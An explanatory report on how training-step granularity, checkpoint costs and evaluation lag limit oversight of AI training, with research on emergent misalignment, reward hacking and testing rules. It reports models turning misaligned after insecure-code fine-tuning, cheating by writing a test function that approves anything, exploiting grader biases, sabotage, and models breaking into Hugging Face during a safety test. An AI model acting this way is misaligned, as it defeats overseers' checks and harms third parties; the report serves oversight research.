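Developers can copy and test a model after any training step, so the number of steps limits how closely anyone can follow its development. Fewer steps would weaken oversight only if important changes happened within a handful of them. The best-documented sudden changes in pre-training took around 2,000 steps. Changes can take far fewer steps in fine-tuning, a short later phase in which developers train a finished model on a narrow set of examples. A whole run may have only 40 steps, and within about five a model can become misaligned, meaning that it acts against what people want from it.

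### Induction heads

Transformers contain attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Mrs".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, and that models become much better at using what they have already read at the same time. The paper measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then hardly changed for the rest of training.

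In their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, the change took place between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. These models processed roughly 1 million tokens per step at that stage, so the change lasted from about step 2,400 to step 4,800. The researchers saved these models only each time the number of steps doubled, for instance at steps 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, so they had at most one checkpoint from during the change. They saved their small models every 50 steps. In those models, the change lasted from about step 1,000 to step 3,000, a period covered by 40 checkpoints, and the curves show a steep but continuous rise.

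The example run would process the same 2.5 billion tokens in 156 steps, or 22 minutes. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the only one from before the change would be the untrained model, and the next would be from well after it.

### Can the test create the jump?

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities appear sudden because of how researchers score them. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved gradually. They mainly compared small models with large ones, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints of a single model.

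The abrupt emergence of induction heads doesn't depend on a strict scoring rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tracked it with four measures in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. Accuracy counts a prediction only if the correct token ranks first. The correct token's average rank also registers improvements that fall short of first place, such as a move from last among 50,257 tokens to second. The other two measure how strongly a head attends to the right place and how much it contributes to the prediction. All four changed abruptly at around the same time, though accuracy rose slightly later than the rest.

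Because of that delay, a developer who tracks only complete successes may notice an ability later than one who also measures partial progress. But some dangers are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that requires ten correct actions in a row does no harm until the model can complete all ten, and the attack's success rate can then climb quickly even if the model's skill at each action grows slowly.

### Following features through pre-training

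Much of the research on later changes relies on open models whose developers published many checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154, at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until training ends at step 143,000. OLMo's developers also published checkpoints every 1,000 steps, but the first one for OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues did not use OLMo because its induction heads had probably formed before the first checkpoint.

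Recent studies look at features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as a plural noun. Comparing features across checkpoints is difficult because the same feature can take a different form a few thousand steps later. Researchers address this with a crosscoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the activity of several checkpoints from one shared list of features. They can then see which features appear in all the checkpoints and which appear in only one.

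*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied crosscoders to models with about 1 billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on a test of grammatical agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 1,900. Early features often responded to word fragments such as "-ans", while later ones responded to broader categories such as plural nouns for people. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most features begin to form around one point in training and that more complex ones likewise appear later.

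A model can also keep changing internally while its test results stay the same. OLMo's accuracy mostly leveled off after 33 billion tokens, but Bayazit and colleagues found that its internal activity kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) examined two smaller Pythia models at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Most appearances and disappearances of features happened in the first 10,000 steps, about 7% of training. The study had only one checkpoint inside that period, so it can't show whether these changes happened in a burst or over thousands of steps.

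Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text regardless of content. In OLMo 1B, their share of all heads rose from 7% to 70% between two neighboring checkpoints in the study. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the two checkpoints are 70,000 steps and almost 150 billion tokens apart, so the rise could have been gradual. Measuring the published checkpoints in between would show whether it was.

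| Change | Steps in which it fell | Share of training | Checkpoints studied in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, small models (Olsson and colleagues) | 1,000–3,000 | 20% | 40 |
| Induction heads, larger models (Olsson and colleagues) | 2,400–4,800 | 1–2% | at most 1 |
| Most feature births and deaths, Pythia (*Features have life history*) | 0–10,000 | 7% | 1 |
| Attention sinks, OLMo 1B (Xu) | 56,000–126,000 | 5% | 0 |

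Checkpoints can also reveal structures that a finished model no longer has. Xu found that the induction heads present early in training overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some early heads stopped functioning as induction heads and others started later, even though the model could perform the task throughout.

### Broad misbehavior after a few fine-tuning steps

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws also made it misbehave on unrelated questions, for example by expressing a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment. Later that year, Turner and colleagues reported that this misalignment can appear suddenly during fine-tuning.

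Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for when misalignment begins. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took about 40 steps with batches of 128 examples, and saved a checkpoint roughly every five steps. They compared each checkpoint with a copy of the model trained on secure code. Both completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model rated the completions.

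Most of the models never became reliably misaligned. The table lists the seven runs that did and, for each, the last checkpoint at which the difference from the secure copy was not statistically significant. The last column shows how much of the intended task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by then.

| Model | Last safe step | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
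| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

In most of these runs, the model learned nearly all of the task before it became misaligned, so a developer who saved checkpoints often enough could have kept one from before the misalignment with most of the skill. Checkpoints at only steps 20 and 40 would not have been enough in three of the seven runs, because those models were already misaligned at step 20. A developer who tested only at the end of training would have missed the opportunity in all seven.

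Misbehavior may rise gradually before and after the last safe step, because even a slow rise becomes statistically significant at some checkpoint. With more test questions, it would become significant earlier. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, however, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew steeply.

Closely spaced checkpoints did not help with every kind of data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of training, and none had learned 90% of the task by then. Giving reckless advice is so close to what the misalignment test measures that the models learned the task and became misaligned together. A second test measured whether the models also became less truthful in general. This happened later in the run, and in four of six cases stopping early prevented it with little loss in task performance.

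The number of steps needed for a given change depends heavily on the learning rate. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide the intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and preserved 98% of the task performance. A lower learning rate also gives a developer more checkpoints for the same amount of change, because the model changes less at each step, but the run takes longer.

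### When a model learns to cheat

In reinforcement learning, a model can discover how to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that when a model learned to cheat on its coding tasks, other misaligned behavior, including sabotage, rose sharply at the same point in training. It may therefore be important to detect when a model learns to cheat.

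In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small Qwen models on programming problems in 325 runs, about 230 steps each on average, and classified every rollout at every step as correct, cheating or neither. In most runs, the instructions mentioned a function that would test the solution but did not show it. A model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that approved anything. The researchers defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

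The onset was hard to predict from how often a model cheated before training. Some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. The order of the problems and chance also affected the onset. When the researchers repeated the same recipe ten times and used five of the runs to predict the typical onset in the other five, their predictions were off by 24% on average. A fixed testing schedule that catches the onset in one run may therefore miss it in the next.

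Deng and colleagues' own simulator did better. After they fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the typical onset in the larger one with an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orderings. These results cover two known loopholes and models with at most 4 billion parameters. The study did not test whether cheating led to other misbehavior.

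Cheating does not always start at a clear point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that learn to exploit the biases of an AI grader. It defines the onset of cheating as the step at which the exploit's frequency and the gap between the biased and clean scores have both passed their thresholds. Because the exploits spread gradually, the researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported a range of onset steps as well as a single one.

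### Do larger batches pack more change into each step?

If a change required a fixed amount of data, quadrupling the batch size would make it happen in a quarter of the steps. Aoyama and colleagues tested this for induction heads by training a model with 50 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens at several batch sizes. The table gives the average over three runs.

| Batch (tokens) | Steps until induction heads start to form | Tokens until then |
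|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 131,000 | 970 | 127 million |
| 524,000 | 810 | 430 million |

An eightfold increase in batch size cut the number of steps by 70%, but a further fourfold increase cut it by only 16%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the critical batch size explains this. The hyperbola from the earlier sections supports their explanation. Fitted to the first two rows, it gives a minimum of about 650 steps and predicts 730 for the third row, reasonably close to the measured 810. Larger batches thus make the change happen in fewer steps, but past some size they stop reducing the number.

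Across 35 models with up to 7 billion parameters, Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of steps before the change begins falls with batch size B as B^−0.37 and also with longer texts. Model size made no difference. For the example run with texts of 8,192 tokens, their formula gives an onset at about step 130, 18 minutes into training. This is probably too early, because the run's batches are eight times as large as any in the study and the formula doesn't account for the flattening in the table. The formula also gives step 360 for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, in which the change began around step 1,000, perhaps because the learning rate was still rising at that point.

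These measurements concern the start of the change. Batch size had no consistent effect on how steep the rise was afterward. The effect of a larger batch on the time a developer has to react depends on the hardware. On the same chips, training time grows with the number of tokens, so induction heads would form later with larger batches. If the developer added chips to keep the time per step constant, the heads would form sooner.

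Deng and colleagues found that larger batches in reinforcement learning can make cheating start earlier. They raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 and 64, which enlarged the batch from 256 rollouts to as many as 1,024. This is probably because a model has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it, and a larger batch gives it more chances. If one rollout in a thousand cheats, a batch of 256 has a 23% chance of containing at least one case, while a batch of 1,024 has a 64% chance.

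Very large batches can also leave few checkpoints to test. In Tencent's experiment with 4,096 problems per update, the model reached its target in six updates, so only five intermediate versions existed. With 64 problems per update, there were 199. Here the number of steps does limit how finely anyone can inspect the model, although the smaller batch does not guarantee that each version differs only slightly from the last.

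The evidence does not cover the cases that matter most for oversight. Schreiber and Goldstein used a single batch size, so their results do not show whether larger batches would make misalignment appear in fewer fine-tuning steps. The measurements of induction heads only cover batches of up to 2 million tokens, far smaller than those used to train recent large models, and they concern a harmless ability.

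### Signals available at every step

Developers can learn something about a model without running a full test, because each training step produces a loss and a gradient, and in reinforcement learning also rollouts and rewards.

The loss is an average over so many predictions that only a widespread change shows up in it. Induction heads cause a small bump in the curve, but Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would barely register. The loss is more informative in fine-tuning on harmful examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell. In some runs, though, the loss dropped quickly and then stayed flat, and was of little use after that. Developers also expect the loss to fall in harmless training, so they can't treat a fall as a warning unless they already suspect the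 data.

The size of the gradient may show that something is changing but not what. Arnold and Lörch reported in 2025 that it peaks during fine-tuning on harmful data, before the model's behavior changes. The peak could give a developer some advance notice, but a developer who tests the model right at the peak could find nothing wrong and stop looking too soon.

Internal signals could be more specific. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property, such as whether the model is cheating, from the model's internal activity. But a probe trained on one checkpoint becomes less accurate on others, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so developers may have to retrain it as the model changes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of cheating often appear inside a model before they appear in its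 answer. This gives advance notice within a single answer, but it doesn't show that a probe can predict what the model will do a hundred training steps later.

Two studies looked for such predictions and got different results. Xu measured how many independent directions a head's output spans. For every induction head in the sample, this number was already elevated at or before the first checkpoint at which the head did its job. But Xu chose heads that had become induction heads by the end of training, so the result doesn't show how often an elevated number would be a false positive. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) used a stricter test, announced in advance, of whether a head's weights reveal its later role before the head forms. Across 22 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models, the weights did not reliably identify the head that later tracked the previous token.

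Another option is to monitor the direction in which training moves the parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Fierro and Roger, who compared a model's fine-tuning updates with a direction associated with misalignment and could detect misalignment without asking the model any questions. The evidence so far comes from models with 7 billion parameters, and training on insecure code rarely causes emergent misalignment in models of that size.

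Rewards are the easiest signal to collect in reinforcement learning, but the reward a model trains on goes up when it cheats successfully. A separate measure of whether the model solved the task, called the true reward, is more useful. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward stopped rising in two models when they began to cheat, and fell in two others. Computing the true reward requires a check that the model can't fool. A developer who could run such a check on every rollout would normally train on its result, so comparing the two rewards is most practical when the check is too slow or expensive for that.

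The training reward can still help a developer decide when to run a full test. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), researchers saved checkpoints every 2, 5 or 10 steps, depending on the task, and tested the next one only after the reward had risen by a set amount. They therefore tested more often when the model was changing quickly and skipped periods when it changed little. They note that with the wider spacings, the reward could pass through intermediate levels between two saved checkpoints, leaving no checkpoint at those levels to test later.

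## What does it cost to save, test and reverse a run in progress?

A developer can save a large model while pausing training for less than a second, and can reload it within minutes, but a thorough test of dangerous abilities can take days. In the example run, a step takes 8.3 seconds, so a three-day test takes as long as 31,250 steps. How often anyone can usefully inspect a model therefore depends much more on how long the tests take than on the number of steps.

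### How large is a checkpoint?

To resume training with AdamW, a developer has to store each parameter and its two running averages, which take 12 bytes in total at 4 bytes each. Tao and colleagues saved a model with 167 billion parameters, and the checkpoint took up 2.0 terabytes (TB), almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. It also held the position in the training data, the state of the random number generator and a few other records, which need hardly any space.

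Some training systems also store a 2-byte copy of each parameter, for a total of 14 bytes per parameter. Muon keeps one running average instead of two, so the formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) gives 10 bytes for each parameter trained with Muon.

Testing a model requires only its parameters, and 2 bytes per parameter is usually enough. The table compares full checkpoint sizes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, with the size of a copy that stores only the parameters at 2 bytes each.

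| Parameters | Checkpoint for resuming training | Copy for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 105 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 912 GB | 140 GB |
| 405 billion | 5.3 TB | 0.8 TB |
| 1 trillion | 15 TB | 2 TB |

### How long does a save take?

The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to stop training until the chips have written it to storage. A faster method copies the data into the servers' main memory, resumes training and writes to storage in the background. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports that this cut the pause for a 232 GB checkpoint from 23.6 seconds to 5.4 at Argonne National Laboratory. An early version crashed the training run because the background writes competed with the chips for the network.

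Pauses at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, are much shorter. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 8,960 GPUs. Each save interrupted training for 0.59 seconds and finished in the background after 51 seconds. Loading a checkpoint took 129 seconds. A later ByteDance system saves after every step and slows training by less than 1%, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It places backup copies on other machines in the cluster, so a restart doesn't have to wait for remote storage.

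Preparing a copy for testing can take longer than saving the checkpoint. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with 923 GB checkpoints. Writing one to the training machine's own disk took 71 seconds, and exporting the parameters for testing at first added 236 seconds. A better export method cut the total pause from 307 seconds to 102. The time a save takes depends on the size of the model, not the batch size, so saving after every step takes up a smaller share of the run when batches are large and steps are long.

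Keeping all the checkpoints is harder than making them. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a storage system that could hold 240,000 TB and write 2 TB per second. At that speed, a 5.3 TB checkpoint takes less than three seconds to write. But about 45,000 of them would fill the system, so with a model of this size, the example run could keep only one every 21 steps, or every three minutes. If the developer kept only 2-byte copies of the weights, the system could hold one for about every third step.

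### Hardware failures already force frequent saves

One faulty chip usually stops an entire run, because the chips have to combine their gradients at every step. The developer then has to restart from the last checkpoint. During 54 days of training on up to 16,000 GPUs, Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of them.

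Saving more often reduces the work lost in each failure but adds pauses. *GoCkpt* (2025) expresses the balance as

share of time lost = P/I + I/(2F) + R/F

Here I is the interval between saves, P the pause for each save, F the average time between failures and R the time needed to reload. The second term is I/(2F) because a failure wipes out half an interval of work on average. The loss is smallest when

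I = √(2PF)

At Llama 3's failure rate, a developer should save every 12 minutes if each save pauses training for 23.6 seconds, and every two minutes, or 14 steps of the example run, if the pause is 0.59 seconds. MLCommons uses a simpler rule of 20 saves between failures, or one every 9.3 minutes for 16,000 chips and every 1.5 minutes for 100,000. Wan, Liu and colleagues cite intervals of 30 minutes or 100 steps as typical for systems that save to remote storage.

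Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at Meta. Restarting the whole cluster took 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. The team divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When one group fails, the others keep training, and the repaired group copies the current state from a healthy one. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

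Such a system also gives developers less reason to save checkpoints. Meta's system saves a permanent one every 100 steps, about every 33 minutes, although failures happen almost twice as often. At that rate, the example run would still produce about 3,900 checkpoints in 90 days, many more than anyone could test thoroughly.

### How long does a test take?

Automatic benchmarks are the quickest tests. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the model writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and a server generates 5,000 tokens per second. One server would finish in 33 minutes, and ten would finish in about three. Foreman tracked four such benchmarks during several training runs and found that a model with 20 billion parameters improved faster per training token than models with 2 billion.

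Developers can run these tests on separate chips while training continues. Over six months, Wan, Han and colleagues counted 19,844 cases in which a test at ByteDance needed a checkpoint rearranged for a different set of GPUs. A separate conversion job used to delay these tests by about ten minutes on average. Their system instead rearranges the checkpoint while loading it.

Tests of agents take longer because the model has to work through whole tasks, which can last hours however many chips are available.

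Other questions about a model require tests with people. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* describes a student who built a small nuclear fusion device in 36 hours with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A multiple-choice test can measure what a model knows about fusion, but to measure how much it speeds up a beginner, researchers have to compare people who use the model with people who don't. Such a trial takes at least as long as the task, plus the time to recruit participants and assess their work. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful, is also limited by how fast people can work.

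The results can also be hard to interpret. The magazine asks what a developer should do if 6 of 100 copies of a model complete a dangerous task, or if 60 do. Time spent deciding further delays any response to the test.

GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for OpenAI's later model o3, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the shorter o3 tests described them as less thorough. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that larger security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive because they use so much compute.

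Testing can also be dangerous. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers therefore need secure test environments, which take time to prepare.

The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers suggested treating at least 20 business days as a sign that testers had enough time to test for most serious risks. Inference Magazine says the draft gave outside testers seven days. The table converts these periods, and two assumed ones, into steps of the example run.

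| Test | Duration | Steps during the test | Tokens during the test | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic benchmark (assumed) | 1 hour | 430 | 7 billion | 0.05% |
| Test of dangerous abilities (assumed) | 3 days | 31,000 | 500 billion | 3.3% |
| Outside testing, EU draft | 7 days | 73,000 | 1.2 trillion | 8% |
| Full assessment, EU draft | 20 business days | 290,000 | 4.7 trillion | 31% |

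Tests of different checkpoints can overlap, unlike training steps. With enough staff and chips, a developer could start a new three-day test every day and get a result every day. But each result would still describe the model as it was three days earlier. More resources allow more tests, but they can't always shorten the evaluation lag, the time between saving a checkpoint and having its test results.

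### Why is an unfinished model hard to test?

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because it has not yet learned to use that ability. Models usually become good at following instructions and using tools only after pre-training. A tester can still use multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the answers, but the model may be unable to complete a task that requires many independent actions.

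Testing a checkpoint can understate what the finished model will be able to do. For most of its pre-training, Llama 3 405B could handle texts of only about 8,000 tokens. Meta raised this limit to 128,000 over roughly the last 800 billion tokens of pre-training, then put the model through six rounds of further training on instructions and human preferences. A checkpoint saved before Meta raised the limit would have failed any task that required keeping track of 50,000 tokens, even if it already had the necessary knowledge.

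Developers can learn more about a checkpoint by finishing a copy of it before testing. They lower the copy's learning rate, which usually reduces the loss, then fine-tune it and give it tools. In the OLMo 1B experiments described earlier, the researchers lowered the learning rate over 50 billion tokens. In the example run, training on that many tokens would take 7 hours on all the chips, or three days on a tenth of them. If a three-day test follows the slower option, the lag grows to six days and a trillion tokens, not counting the fine-tuning.

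Safety training can also hide a model's abilities, because the model refuses to help. OpenAI has therefore given outside testers early checkpoints as well as versions with fewer safeguards. Early access gives testers more time, but they have to judge how much the remaining training will add to the model's abilities. If an early checkpoint fails a test, they may need to repeat the test on a later one.

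### Should training stop during a test?

If the developer pauses the example run ten times for three days each, the run takes 120 days instead of 90. With 16,000 GPUs, each pause takes up about 1.2 million GPU-hours. Less of that time is wasted if the developer uses the chips for experiments or for the test itself during the pause.

Testing alongside training adds no time if the tests run on other chips, but each result arrives after another 31,250 steps, or half a trillion tokens, of training. If a test finds a serious problem, the developer may have to discard the three days of training since the tested checkpoint. This approach still adds less time than pausing unless all ten tests find such a problem. The main advantage of pausing is that the developer doesn't create a more capable model before knowing whether the current one is dangerous.

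The next table shows how the lag of a three-day test varies between runs. The rows with larger batches assume about a third more data, in line with the critical batch size formulas discussed earlier. The last row is the 17-day run on Google's chips described at the start.

| Run | Time per step | Lag in steps | Lag in tokens | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run, 90 days | 8.3 s | 31,000 | 0.5 trillion | 3.3% |
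| Batch × 4, same chips, 120 days | 33 s | 7,800 | 0.5 trillion | 2.5% |
| Batch × 4, chips × 4, 30 days | 8.3 s | 31,000 | 2 trillion | 10% |
| Faster steps, 17 days | 1.6 s | 165,000 | 2.6 trillion | 18% |

Quadrupling the batch on the same chips cuts the lag to a quarter as many steps, but the model still processes half a trillion tokens during the test. Steps are therefore a poor measure of how far training gets ahead of the tests. Adding chips puts training further ahead because the model processes more tokens in the same three days. To keep the lag at 3.3% of the 17-day run, testers would have to finish within 14 hours.

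The lag can be an even bigger problem in reinforcement learning. If a three-day test had started at the same time as Alibaba's 75-hour Qwen run, the run would have completed about 46 of its 48 updates before the test finished. Pausing the run during the test would have nearly doubled its length.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

To reverse a run, the developer stops training, loads an earlier checkpoint, changes whatever caused the problem and continues from there. Stopping and reloading take minutes, but the model loses everything it has learned since the checkpoint, including useful abilities. If the developer goes back three days, repeating the work takes another three days on the same chips.

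A full checkpoint lets developers repeat training exactly. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps after improving their code, to check that the loss follows exactly the same path. But a problem in the data or the settings will also return unless the developer changes something. To keep a sudden rise in the loss from recurring, for instance, developers may skip the batches that caused it or adjust the learning rate.

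Developers often interrupt runs to change them. Wan, Liu and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data in three months, across more than 778,000 training jobs. With their system, applying a code change takes about a minute, even on 16,384 GPUs. The table gives examples from individual runs.

| Run | Reason | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, two months | Failures during training | Restarted manually 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines |
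| Llemma, 7 billion parameters | Invalid loss after step 42,000 of a planned 48,000 | Ended the run early |
| Two ByteDance models on 9,600 GPUs | Changes to code and data; faulty code | Restarted 20 and 31 times for changes; returned to older code 12 and 14 times |
| Meta model on 32,000 GPUs | Invalid or corrupted numbers | Traced 37 interruptions to seven machines |
| Llama 3 405B | Weak areas and low-quality data | Changed the mix of data without going back |

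Foreman lists the OPT-175B restarts. The Llemma case comes from *Llemma* (2023), a report on a mathematics model, which gives unstable training or faulty hardware as the suspected cause. Returning to older code, as ByteDance did, differs from reversing a model because a developer can restore old code and still keep the latest parameters.

These developers acted because of technical faults, data quality or performance, not because a model had become dangerous or dishonest. The closest evidence on reversing behavior comes from the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, in which a checkpoint saved before the model became misaligned often had most of the intended skill.

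In reinforcement learning, a developer who discovers that a model has learned to cheat can correct the reward and continue from the current version. But the model may have picked up other bad habits along with the cheating, and the corrected reward may not remove them. Going back to a checkpoint from before the cheating removes them all, including those nobody has noticed. Rollouts from the later versions are then much less useful, because they come from a model the developer has abandoned.

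The developer also needs to know how far to go back. Salpekar and colleagues report that when corrupted calculations disturbed Meta's run, finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. A change in the model's behavior is unlikely to leave such an obvious trace.

Suppose a developer tests the example run every nine days, and each test takes three days. If a bad behavior begins just after a checkpoint that passes, the next test will reveal it 12 days later. The developer then loses 12 days of training by going back to the checkpoint that passed. If the developer also saved the model every 1,000 steps, the behavior could have started at any of about 94 points between the two tested checkpoints. Repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and halving the range would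 find the last good one in seven rounds, but seven three-day tests take 21 days. An automatic test for that behavior could reduce the search to hours.

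## How often do developers and regulators require tests during training?

The main safety rules for AI developers require thorough tests before a model's release but leave the timing of tests during training largely to the developer. Regulators and companies set test intervals in calendar time or effective compute rather than training steps, or they require a test at a certain stage of development or before an event, such as the first use of a model inside the company. The unit matters because six months is longer than many training runs, and a fourfold rise in compute can take up three quarters of a run.

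### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes how developers can meet these obligations. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the law. The final text of July 2025 distinguishes lighter tests from a full risk assessment.

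Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, throughout a model's life, including during training. Each developer chooses the trigger points for these tests and has to justify them in the safety framework it shares with the EU's AI Office. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses per answer or which tools it has. Earlier drafts of the Code named two- to fourfold rises in effective compute, but the final text gives no number. Developers who follow the Code may therefore test at very different intervals.

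In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must do this at least before it places the model on the market, and again if something undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as further training or a serious incident. For its most capable models, the developer also sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed. The final text keeps the third draft's example of 20 business days as enough time for most tests.

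Developers also commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so a bad result could stop a run. They must leave a safety margin for how much the model may improve after the assessment. Because of the evaluation lag, this margin has to cover whatever the model learns before the next result arrives, but Samwald and colleagues give no figure for it.

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on August 2 to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How far these powers apply during training is less clear. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of its large pre-training run, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes companies'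 internal testing from the law.

### A more specific schedule

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer could write to follow the Code. METR drafted it for a hypothetical company and does not present it as its own recommendation. The company would run lighter tests at points that include:

- each doubling of effective compute
- the end of each phase of post-training, the training that follows pre-training
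- before new teams get access to the model, or the model gets new tools
- before the model runs significant operations inside the company
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks

These points were only examples in METR's August 2025 version, but the November version makes them part of the company's commitment. Both versions leave a blank for the company to justify its choice, so the template contains no argument for testing at every doubling rather than, say, every fourfold rise.

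The list combines several units because each has gaps. A rule based on compute is easy to apply during pre-training but can miss a short fine-tuning phase that changes a model's behavior. A rule based on stages covers that phase but may require no test during months of pre-training. Access to new tools can make a model more dangerous even if its parameters stay the same.

### How Anthropic replaced its fourfold rule

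Anthropic used to combine compute with calendar time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had assessed. Either of two conditions was enough:

1. On automated tests in areas relevant to serious risks, the model had improved as much as it would with at least four times the effective compute.
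2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

A checkpoint met the first condition if it performed as well as Anthropic would expect from a model with four times the old model's training compute, even if better algorithms let it reach that level with less compute. A sudden jump in ability could therefore bring the assessment forward, if the automated tests detected it. Anthropic planned to track this performance during pre-training, using data from areas such as coding and science.

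For fine-tuning, the company used calendar time, with six months between assessments, because it had no way to express the resulting improvements as effective compute. Alibaba's reinforcement learning run with its largest Qwen model took 75 hours, so 58 runs of that length could fit back to back in six months.

To account for what a model might learn between assessments, Anthropic also made informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. An earlier version of the policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be safe after considerably more scaling than the fourfold interval allowed. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its history of the policy that the tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. This weakens the case for wide intervals, which are safe only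 if developers can predict what will happen between tests.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six after completing a round of tests three days late. The company said that the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. A critic in the LessWrong thread *anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked whether the three-month limit had applied during training, or only the fourfold rule.

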